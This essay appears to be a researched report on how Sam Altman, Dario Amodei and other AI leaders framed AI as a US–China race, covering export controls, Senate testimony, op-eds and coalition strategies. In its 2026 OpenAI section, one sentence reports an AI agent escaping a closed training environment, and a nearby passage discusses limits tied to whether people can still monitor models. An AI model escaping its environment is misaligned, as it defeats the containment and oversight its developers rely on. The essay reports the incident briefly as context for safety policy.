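# Which AI company leaders took up the language of a US–China race in 2024, and which held back

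## What race rhetoric is, and what company leaders said before 2024

Since about 2017, American officials, politicians and business people have increasingly described the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between the United States and China. In 2024 several heads of AI companies spoke in these terms. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei of its rival Anthropic wrote about a contest between democracies and autocracies, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, kept asking for international cooperation. Others, such as Alex Karp of Palantir and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, whose companies sell AI to the American military, were already using the language of a race before 2024.

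### Five markers

Race rhetoric is public language that presents AI development as a contest between the United States and China which one side must win. A mention of China is not enough to make a speech race rhetoric, and a speaker can preach a race without ever using the word. Five markers let a reader check any text:

- the speaker names China, or autocracies in general, as the rival;
- the speaker says that one side must win;
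- the speaker presents the contest as democracy against autocracy;
- the speaker attaches a policy request;
- the speaker leaves room for cooperation with China, or leaves none.

An invented example of race rhetoric is "America must build the most powerful AI before Beijing does, so that free nations write the rules, and Congress should speed up permits for data centres." Beijing is the rival, and "must" and "before" call for a winner. "Free nations" sets democracies against autocracies. The speaker asks for faster permits and offers China no cooperation. If "we" replaced "free nations", the sentence would still describe a race between two countries, but not between political systems. If the speaker added "while our scientists and theirs keep talking about accidents", that would leave room for cooperation without giving up the race. "Chinese laboratories are a year behind ours" names China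 but is only an estimate, and doesn't say that either country must win.

A text counts as race rhetoric if it names the rival and demands victory. The other markers show what kind of race rhetoric it is and what the speaker wants from it. A speaker who doesn't mention cooperation has not ruled it out, and a short newspaper article has less room for qualifications than a long essay. An internationalist framing treats advanced AI as a shared problem that needs cooperation across borders, including with China. A single text can contain both race rhetoric and an internationalist framing.

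Whether company leaders talk about a race is a separate matter from whether China is in fact racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, kept the two apart, weighing the risks of the race narrative alongside those of an actual race. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, argued that the narrative alone makes safety precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's later conclusion that the story of a US–China race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. The second claim is a conjecture about how Beijing would react, but if it is right, company leaders can help cause a race by talking about one.

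### AGI and open weights

Many speakers treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, as the finish line of the race. Companies define it differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Google compares it with the cognitive abilities of the human brain. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI".

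AGI matters to race rhetoric because of a further belief that whoever builds it first gains a lasting advantage. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 history of the narrative, breaks the view that spread through Washington after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 into three parts: AGI is near, it will arrive suddenly, and the first country to have it will dominate the rest. Someone who accepts all three has a strong reason to slow China down, almost regardless of the consequences. Both this camp and those who doubt the three claims talk of "winning the race", but the doubters tend to mean diffusion, the spread of American AI products and standards around the world. The two camps favor nearly opposite policies on selling technology abroad.

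The other technical idea is open weights. An AI model's abilities depend on its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model performs well. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading models. It can also publish them, as Meta, the owner of Facebook, did with its Llama models, so that anyone can download, run and adapt the model. Once the weights are published, developers in both China and the United States can get them, and the company cannot withdraw them. A leader who releases open weights can therefore hardly ask the government to keep American models from China, and has a strong reason to argue that openness is how America wins.

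### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set off alarm in the United States. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The plan's targets for the core AI industry were more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

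The plan gives some support to the American reading. It calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and says it should strengthen national defence. But it also discusses ageing, health care and industrial upgrading at length, promises laws and ethical norms, and admits that China lagged behind developed countries in core algorithms and high-end chips. The plan shows that the government wanted to lead an industry, but it is weak evidence of a sprint for AGI.

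American companies soon began using the plan's ambitions in their own arguments. Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to *New Yorker* reporting that Transformer cites. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), warned senators about falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, answered calls to break up technology companies by saying that nobody was going to break up the Chinese ones.

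AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) collects many such cases. In 2021 an industry association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google published a paper on the national security dangers of antitrust bills. Twelve former security officials followed with a similar letter, and *Politico* found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology companies. The next year a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race with China in arguing against a federal privacy bill. The institute, a longstanding critic of these companies, calls the antitrust argument cynical, but the quotations cannot establish motive. It makes a stronger case when it points out that, while American lobbyists were portraying China as a place where technology companies did as they liked, the Chinese government was tightening antitrust enforcement against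 Alibaba and Tencent and writing data protection law.

In these cases the policy request was mostly to be left alone. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence asked for much more. Congress had set up the fifteen-member commission, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. According to Fox Business, in *Former Google CEO*, its members included serving executives of Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. The commission delivered its final report in March 2021, and the covering letter is a good place to test the markers. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, named China as the rival and wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". They called it "a values competition" and contrasted the democratic use of AI with Chinese surveillance and repression. Among other things, they requested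 $40 billion for federal AI research and perhaps $35 billion for domestic chipmaking.

Four markers were clearly present three years before Altman and Amodei wrote their essays. The commissioners were, however, more open to cooperation than their reputation suggests. In *Joint Written Testimony*, given to Congress that month, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) asked the government to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and to coordinate export controls on chipmaking equipment with allies. They also asked it to discuss with competitors how AI affects stability in a crisis, and to seek a commitment from Russia and China that only human beings may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Klein, reporting for the *South China Morning Post*, quoted the commission's view that the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research".

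The Biden administration took up the chip part of this programme. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's export control office announced rules that greatly widened earlier export controls, the legal limits on what companies may sell abroad. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out, the rules work at several points of the supply chain:

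- Sellers need a licence to send China the most powerful computing chips, or other controlled items meant for its supercomputers.
- Sellers of equipment need a licence to supply Chinese factories that make advanced chips, including processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and newer. If the factory is Chinese-owned, officials start from the presumption that they will refuse.
- American citizens and companies need a licence to help such factories develop or produce advanced chips.

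Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, which only specialised chips can do fast enough to be practical. Governments can obstruct the sale of advanced chips more easily than the spread of software and ideas, because the chips are physical goods that few companies can make, and those companies depend on equipment from a handful of countries. The State Council had listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses.

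Officials justified the rules by pointing to Chinese weapons programmes, military decision-making and human rights abuses. Arnold & Porter (2022), a law firm advising exporters, noted that the bureau had also tied the controls to a speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, on the need to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". That aim is broader than keeping a weapon from an army, because it has no natural stopping point.

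China could still buy advanced chips under the rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the American chip designer Nvidia made versions of its best processors for the Chinese market, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Officials tightened the rules in 2023 to cover these chips too. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain. It also describes Chinese developers adapting with models that need less computing power.

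AI Now Institute has described a second phase of the "AI arms race", in which competition with China was cited not only to resist regulation but also to support subsidies, public investment and export controls. The export controls of October 2022 gave company leaders a specific policy to try to tighten or loosen, and their companies' interests in it differed. Nvidia loses sales when the rules tighten, while Anthropic sells no chips and has Chinese competitors that need them.

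### 2023: appeals for cooperation, and the Senate hearings

In 2023, the year before AI company leaders supposedly turned to race rhetoric, public statements about AI seemed to favour caution and cooperation. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In May, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In June, Altman told a Beijing conference that the world needed Chinese researchers' help with AI safety. In November, the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England.

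In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings covered rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Twenty-one witnesses testified over about fifteen hours. Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, each testified at one of the first three hearings, all held in 2023.

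Leach used thematic analysis, which involved reading the testimony, marking passages of one to six lines, and grouping them into recurring themes. Three themes were common among industry witnesses and taken up by senators: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies advance the nation's values and interests by building it. Leach calls the last of these "AI nationalism" and finds that industry witnesses frequently treated rivalry between countries as a fact of nature. Leach also points out a tension in their case, since they described AI as unstoppable but also as so delicate that anything beyond light regulation might stall it.

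The study is useful evidence of the climate of opinion, but not of how common race rhetoric was. Leach worked alone, chose the quotations as representative, and did not count how often each theme occurred. The quotations on rivalry are also milder than their label suggests when judged by the five markers. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, wanted senators to weigh security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead", but he named no rival in that passage. Rijul Gupta, head of the deepfake-detection company DeepMedia, did name China, as a model of regulation to avoid. Under this heading Leach quotes Altman only on sparing small companies and open-source developers from new rules, and does not quote Amodei or Smith. The passage most like the essays of 2024 came from a senator, Chris Coons of Delaware, who said that Beijing wanted AI to reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party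 and asked how America could promote AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy".

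## OpenAI: Sam Altman's change of language between 2023 and 2024

In June 2023 Sam Altman asked Chinese researchers to help make advanced AI safe. In July 2024 he wrote in the *Washington Post* that the world had to choose between a democratic AI and an authoritarian one. This sharp contrast is good evidence that he turned to race rhetoric within about a year, but the shift is less clear over a longer period. Altman reportedly warned American officials about a Chinese AI project as early as 2017, and by late 2026 he was asking for international rules again.

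### The Beijing speech

On 10 June 2023 Altman spoke by video link to the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute. Caixin's *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023), a Bloomberg report, places the speech during the Asian leg of a tour to promote AI governance. It quotes him as saying "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher".

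Altman's main subject was alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually intend. He argued that the problem was hard enough to need the best minds from around the world, and that China had some of the best AI researchers. He acknowledged that great powers have their differences, but said they had still worked together on what mattered most.

This framing was internationalist, with hardly any race rhetoric, and it presented China as a partner. It matched what OpenAI was publishing at the time. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had proposed an international agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. According to DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation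 for superintelligent AIs*, companies would follow the agency's rules voluntarily and national governments would also put them into effect. In the OpenAI post, the three also wrote that "people around the world should democratically decide" the limits on AI systems.

Altman's Beijing speech is weak evidence that he had no worries about Chinese power in 2023, because a guest at a conference there is unlikely to criticize autocracy in front of the hosts. But the May post, which was written for the general public, supports the same conclusion.

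### Two worlds

Altman began his op-ed of 25 July 2024, *Who will control the future of AI?*, by presenting a choice between two futures. In one, the United States and its allies develop AI that spreads the technology's benefits and opens access to it. In the other, countries or movements that "don't share our values" use AI to entrench and expand their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He said that America was ahead, but that authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake it. He cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world, and China's aim of leading in AI by 2030.

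Altman then said that if authoritarian governments took the lead, they would keep a close hold on AI's scientific, medical and educational benefits. He said they would also force American and other companies to share user data, and would use the technology to spy on their own citizens or to build "next-generation cyberweapons" for use against other countries.

Altman explained little of how these harms would come about. A government can spy on its own citizens with AI that is a year or two behind the best, so that harm hardly depends on which country leads in AI. To force American companies to share data, China would need leverage over them, such as control of a technology they could not do without, and Altman did not say how it would get that leverage. His point about cyberweapons is stronger, since an attacker with better tools than the defender has an advantage. The choice he presented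 is also too narrow. Two powers could stay roughly level, or a few private companies could control the most powerful AI with little public say.

Altman also described a different danger in the op-ed. In Beijing he had worried that very capable AI would be hard to control whoever built it, but in the op-ed he worried that the wrong governments would own it. He did not mention alignment, AGI or superintelligence, and he raised safety only in the last of his requests. He also changed how he used the word "democratic", from describing a way for people everywhere to make decisions about AI in the 2023 post to describing one group of countries in 2024.

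By the five markers, the op-ed is race rhetoric of the democratic-versus-autocratic kind. Altman named China and Russia, wanted the democratic vision to prevail, and attached requests. But he was more guarded than some of the coverage suggests. He named China only twice, once as a rival and once as a country to talk to, and the phrase "AI race" appears only in his paraphrase of Putin. He was blunter in an interview the day before, quoted in Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*: "We need the democratic — small 'd' democratic — world to win here."

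### The four requests

Altman wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition of like-minded countries", and said that American government and industry had to get four things right:

- **Security:** AI companies should build defences against hackers who want to steal model weights and training data, and the government should help them.
- **Infrastructure:** Policymakers should work with companies to build many more data centres and power plants. The country should also invest in training AI researchers and engineers.
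- **Commercial diplomacy:** The government should make clear how it will apply export controls and foreign investment rules as other countries build data centres. That includes saying which chips, training data and code can go abroad.
- **Global norms:** Countries should find new ways to agree on how to develop and use AI, with a role for the global south and a continuing dialogue with China.

Altman asked for more than public money, since his security request would also require the companies themselves to act. On exports, he asked for clarity about the controls and did not say whether they should be tighter or looser, although GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* describes him as urging "additional export controls". Clear rules are useful to any company that plans to build abroad. In his passage on export controls, Altman also argued that supplying open-source models to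 coalition countries would strengthen America's advantage, although OpenAI kept the weights of its own leading models private.

### How a company's need became a national one

The infrastructure request is the best example of what the premise of a race can do for a company. OpenAI needs huge numbers of chips to train its models and to serve its customers, and the chips need buildings, electricity and cooling. Normally a company that wants permits, power lines or public money has to compete with other claimants, such as households worried about their electricity bills. Altman's argument took another route:

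1. Either democracies or autocracies will lead in AI, and it would be terrible if autocracies did.
2. America's lead is not secure.
3. Infrastructure decides who leads. It is "destiny", Altman wrote, and he credited America's decades at the centre of the digital revolution to the early laying of fibre-optic and coaxial cables.
4. So policymakers must help companies build far more data centres and power plants.

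If the first three steps are right, a state that turns down a data centre is weakening the democratic side, and a household worried about its bill is arguing against national security. Altman also told Axios that the states had to do more to provide "data centers and power and water and manufacturing".

The argument may be right even though OpenAI would benefit from its conclusion. If computing power decides who leads in AI, the United States needs a great deal of it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence asked for tens of billions of dollars on similar grounds in 2021.

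The argument supports more than Altman asked for, including policies that would not favour OpenAI. It supports building computing power on American soil whoever owns it, including public facilities for university researchers, while Altman asked for partnerships that would "equip U.S. firms". It also supports compulsory security standards, because a rival that steals a model's weights benefits from the infrastructure without building it. Altman proposed only that government and companies work together on security.

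The argument should also restrict where OpenAI builds. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026, in the *New Yorker*) reports that Altman is driving the construction of AI infrastructure, some of it in "foreign autocracies". OpenAI could defend this on the grounds that a country that runs on American technology is less likely to turn to China, and the op-ed did foresee data centres abroad. But this defence changes the argument, because it divides countries into America's partners and China's, and a partner need not be a democracy.

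### What was left of cooperation

Altman still supported cooperation with China in 2024, writing that setting global norms would "require us to engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue". But he gave China a smaller role than he had in Beijing, where he wanted its scientists to help solve the central technical problem. In the op-ed, he treated China as a government to talk to while the coalition kept its lead.

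Altman also gave less weight to his earlier proposal for an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, calling it "just one potential model". A second option was to link the government AI safety institutes that Britain, Japan and others were setting up, and to add an investment fund. Countries that committed to "democratic AI protocols" could draw on the fund to expand their computing capacity.

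Altman's remaining model was the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses. The US government set it up in 1998, and it later became an independent non-profit with representatives from around the world. ICANN suits the idea of a coalition that America starts and others join later. It is a weaker model for safety than the IAEA, because rules on dangerous AI would need someone to catch violators. IAEA inspectors check whether countries are diverting nuclear material, while ICANN maintains a shared directory that nearly everyone wants kept in order anyway.

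### The critics

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to require safety measures, responded the day the op-ed appeared. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), its director, Jason Green-Lowe, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls but called the safety part "vaporware", a term for products that are announced but never delivered. He said Altman was "just asking for investments that will benefit his business" while leaving international rules to the distant future. The group had its own cause to promote, but the op-ed supports its main complaint, because Altman requested no binding rule for AI companies, whereas his 2023 post had sketched an agency to oversee them.

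In GZERO Media, Scott Bade, an analyst at its parent consultancy, Eurasia Group, said that Altman wanted to make the AI industry a "national champion", and that every new technology sector tells Washington it is essential to American power and therefore deserves subsidies. Industrial lobbyists have long made this claim, and it is sometimes true, but the comparison doesn't show whether it is true of AI. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell noted that Altman had not mentioned the effect of AI's electricity use on the climate. She also noted that he worried about hackers stealing training data from companies like OpenAI, but not about those companies taking it from the people who created it.

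GZERO also speculated that Altman may have chosen the timing to be heard by either side, since Kamala Harris had just entered the presidential race and made a Republican victory less certain. The closest Altman came to a reply was before the criticism, when he told Axios that OpenAI would work with whoever won and that AI mattered to the country "much more than" to either party. That answers a charge of partisanship, but not the charge that the requests served OpenAI.

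### The 2017 pitch

Farrow and Marantz's *New Yorker* article, published in April 2026, also describes Altman's earlier warnings about China. According to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, which relays the article's account, Altman repeatedly told US intelligence officials, beginning in 2017, that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a reference to the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

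*Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. Futurism goes further and says the official concluded that Altman had "made it all up", which is stronger than the official's quoted words. Altman may have passed on a rumour that he believed, in a year when China's new AI plan was alarming many Americans. Even so, he seems to have asked for a vast amount of public money based on a claim he could not support. The story depends on what officials told reporters roughly nine years later.

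If the account is right, Altman's public language changed in 2024, but he had already made the same argument in private. In both versions, he argued that China is racing, that America may lose, and that OpenAI or its industry needs resources on a national scale. The op-ed is therefore hard to explain purely by developments in 2024, such as better models or stronger Chinese competitors. Altman may still have been sincere in his Beijing speech, because someone can want help with alignment and also fear that another country will develop advanced AI first. But the earlier private argument suggests that he chose which of these concerns to stress according to his audience.

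### From the op-ed to doubts about export controls

OpenAI was moving closer to the American security establishment in the same period. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, notes that the op-ed came weeks after the company announced that Paul Nakasone, a retired army general and former head of the National Security Agency, would join its board's safety and security committee. Earlier that July, OpenAI had begun blocking developers in China from using its models through its API.

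On 24 October 2024, less than two weeks before the presidential election, the Biden administration issued a memorandum on AI and national security, and OpenAI published a statement of its own approach the same day. The company said that democracies should continue to lead in AI development, guided by values such as freedom, fairness and respect for human rights. It also set out how it would decide which national security work to take on. OpenAI had now adopted the op-ed's framing as company policy, in milder words.

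OpenAI's language hardened after the election. In its economic blueprint of 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office, the company described AI as a race that America can and must win. It repeated its infrastructure argument, but now gave a figure and named the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI projects, and warned that money that did not come to the United States would flow to projects backed by China and strengthen the party. Because the blueprint dates from 2025, in a different political situation, it isn't evidence of how Altman spoke in 2024.

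Altman attended Trump's inauguration. The next day, according to The Information, he appeared with the president and the heads of Oracle and SoftBank to announce Project Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres in the United States. The partners were to raise the money privately, but the government's endorsement gave Altman much of what he had asked for in the op-ed. OpenAI continued to emphasise China that March, in a submission to the White House that mentioned the country more than 30 times.

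Altman never championed export controls, however, and put more faith in building more and in spreading American products. In August 2025 he told reporters that he was worried about China, but when asked whether restricting its chip supply was reassuring, he said his instinct was that it "doesn't work". He suggested that a government might control the wrong thing, or that China might build its own chip factories or find other ways around the rules. He also doubted that anyone could say simply which country was ahead. China might be faster at building the capacity to run models, he said, but the answer might differ for research and products. Altman said competition from Chinese open-weight models was part of the reason OpenAI had just released its own.

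### The proposals of 2026

By 2026 Altman was talking about limits again. In a plan written with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, he called for "coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed". The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* says this fits awkwardly with the plan's other aims, which include building an automated AI researcher.

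The diplomatic setting had changed as well. Curi's *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* (2026) reports that in September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed a channel for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. That week OpenAI proposed international standards, including shared ways to classify and report incidents. Two days later Altman addressed the UN Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common standards for measuring what AI can do and how dangerous it is.

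These proposals repeat parts of the 2024 op-ed. One section of OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* is headed "The United States should lead", and Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, describes the plan in nearly the same words Altman used two years earlier. But the coalition's purpose changed from keeping America's lead in 2024 to safety in 2026.

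Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, says that Altman told his staff that October about three possible ways to govern superintelligence: an international agency like the IAEA, a merger of the main AI laboratories, or one company so far ahead that it could stop all the others. He preferred the agency and rejected the single dominant company. But he also said that OpenAI could not risk falling behind while everyone waited for an agreement, and the competitor he had in mind was Anthropic rather than a Chinese company.

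On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They proposed basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what the models do. To measure progress they suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

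In the 2024 op-ed, the risk of falling behind was a reason to build faster, but in 2026 Altman and Brockman used it to argue for shared rules, so that careful developers would not lose ground to careless ones. OpenAI could cite its own experience of pausing work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. It said the pause had a "real competitive cost". This proposal is harder to dismiss as a sales pitch than the earlier ones, because the limits would also apply to OpenAI.

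China is hardly visible in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Neither Constantin nor Israel National News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports any mention of the country. Altman and Brockman wrote only that "countries" in general "have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems". They wanted a commitment from "every frontier lab", a phrase wide enough to include Chinese ones. Ten days earlier, Trump had said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026), which gave Altman and Brockman an opening. But if only American companies accepted the limits, Altman would again face the question he asked in 2024 about what happens if an authoritarian government takes the lead.

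## Anthropic: Dario Amodei's case for a coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and says its mission is to get humanity safely through the arrival of very powerful AI. In October 2024 he proposed that a coalition of democracies should take the lead in AI, keep advanced chips from its rivals and share the benefits with countries that join. He had asked for parts of this plan more than a year earlier, so his requests changed less than Altman's language did. His reasons changed more than his requests. In 2023 he wanted an American lead mainly so that the country would have room for strict safety rules, and from late 2024 he also wanted it so that democracies would prevail over autocracies.

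### The 2023 testimony

Amodei testified on 25 July 2023 at one of the Senate "Oversight of AI" hearings. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) was mainly about biology. He warned that within two or three years AI might supply the missing steps that make biological weapons hard to produce. He wrote one sentence about the balance of power between nations.

Amodei made three recommendations. The first was that America should "secure the AI supply chain, in order to maintain its lead". That chain runs from the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, to the chips themselves, to finished models, and he wanted strict cybersecurity rules for companies like his own. The second was that every new model should have to pass a set of safety tests before release, which he accepted might slow AI development substantially. The third was public funding for research into how to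 test models.

Amodei wrote that the first recommendation, control of the supply chain, would help with the second by giving America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". He also explained that Anthropic built a technology it considered dangerous because, if America gave the technology up, it would pass to "adversaries who do not share our values". Altman used nearly the same phrase a year later.

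Amodei's Senate testimony falls short of race rhetoric by the five markers, because he named no rival country. But he already wanted the United States to keep its lead and to control chips and chipmaking equipment, so he did not change his mind in October 2024. He later understated this record. In February 2025 Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, asked how someone who had warned about races came to favour export controls. Amodei answered that he had long thought it very important to keep the United States ahead, but that this was the first time he was talking about it, although he had told the Senate much the same eighteen months earlier.

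### The entente strategy

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about how AI could cure diseases, reduce poverty and speed up science. He imagined powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He discussed the contest with autocracies in a section on peace and governance. Amodei expected AI to improve health almost by its nature, but he saw no strong reason to think it would favour democracy. Both sides in a conflict can use it, and autocrats would gain better propaganda and surveillance. He concluded that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives.

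His "current guess" at how to get it was an "entente strategy", with five steps that each depend on an assumption:

1. A coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in powerful AI, if only a temporary one, by scaling up quickly. The members have to be able to act together, and to move fast without losing control of what they build.
2. The coalition secures its supply chain. For this, the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines must all stay on its side, and nobody may steal the finished models.
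3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and equipment. That works only if computing power remains the bottleneck, so that rivals cannot catch up in time with chips of their own or cleverer methods.
4. It uses AI to achieve military superiority, and offers AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Amodei assumes here that armies can put AI to use quickly, that the coalition can share medicines without sharing weapons, and that other countries want the benefits enough to take sides.
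5. It isolates its worst adversaries until they do better by accepting the same terms and giving up the contest. They must prefer this to fighting or sabotage.

Amodei compared the offer of benefits to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. He hoped that, if everything went well, the result would be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

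The fifth assumption matters most, and Amodei argues for it least. A government that expects its rival to gain lasting military superiority has a reason to act before that happens, and China has nuclear weapons. Amodei wrote that the strategy would need "extraordinarily wise decisions about the balance between carrot and stick", but he did not say what the coalition should do if the rival refused its terms.

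The essay uses the rhetoric of a race between democracies and autocracies, although its governance section mentions China only as a country that trade failed to liberalise. Amodei sounded more hesitant than Altman had in July and asked for no public money, but his proposals went further. Altman had asked for clear export rules, while Amodei wanted to withhold chips and turn AI into military power. He left room for China, but only after it had stopped competing and only on the coalition's terms.

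In a footnote, Amodei credited a forthcoming paper with the same title from RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, with setting out roughly the same strategy. Not all of RAND's researchers agree with this strategy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommended that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the race takes.

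### The appeal to Trump

Amodei and Pottinger (2025) put the case to the incoming administration in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published in the *Wall Street Journal* on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump took office. Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term.

Their main concern was that Chinese firms could use shell companies to set up data centres in countries that were still allowed to import American chips. They wanted these countries to get the chips only for data centres that met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts. They also asked the government to track exported hardware and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and its closest partners. They rejected the objection that customers would buy Chinese chips instead, saying that Huawei's best chips were much weaker than Nvidia's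 and that no notable cluster of them existed outside China.

The article used plainer race rhetoric than the essay. Amodei and Pottinger named China, contrasted free societies with totalitarian governments, and said nothing about cooperation. They dropped the offer to share benefits with rivals and the danger of losing control of AI. Instead of the compulsory tests of 2023, they asked only that the administration assess AI's national security threats. A short article aimed at a new president has little room for such things, but what they kept shows what Amodei thought would persuade that reader.

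### A unipolar or a bipolar world

Later that month, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that export controls mattered even more after the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the best American models at lower cost. Many people had concluded from DeepSeek's progress that the controls had failed.

He began by guessing that better methods were cutting the cost of training a model of a given quality by a factor of about four each year. Companies spend the savings on training smarter models, because those are worth so much, so cheaper AI does not reduce the demand for chips. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. If training becomes twice as efficient, the 40% model costs only $5 million, and a company with $10 million to spend trains a better one.

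Amodei then predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips, but said China could not make enough good ones, so the outcome depended on whether it could buy or smuggle them. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion, and he conceded that export controls were never going to stop purchases of that size. At the same price, a million chips would cost $20 billion, and he thought even $10 billion of trade would be hard to hide.

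If China got millions of chips, the world would be bipolar, with very powerful AI in both countries. Amodei didn't expect this balance to last, because he thought China could direct more talent and money to military uses and, with its large industrial base, might take a commanding lead in everything. If China didn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, and the world would be unipolar, at least for a while. He called well-enforced export controls "the only thing" that could keep China from getting millions of chips.

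The argument is weakest on what happens after that. Amodei admitted it was "unclear" whether a unipolar world would last. He saw a possibility that it would, because AI can help build better AI, so a small lead might grow into a durable one. But in *Machines of Loving Grace* he had expected this feedback to have a smaller effect than people might imagine, since extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

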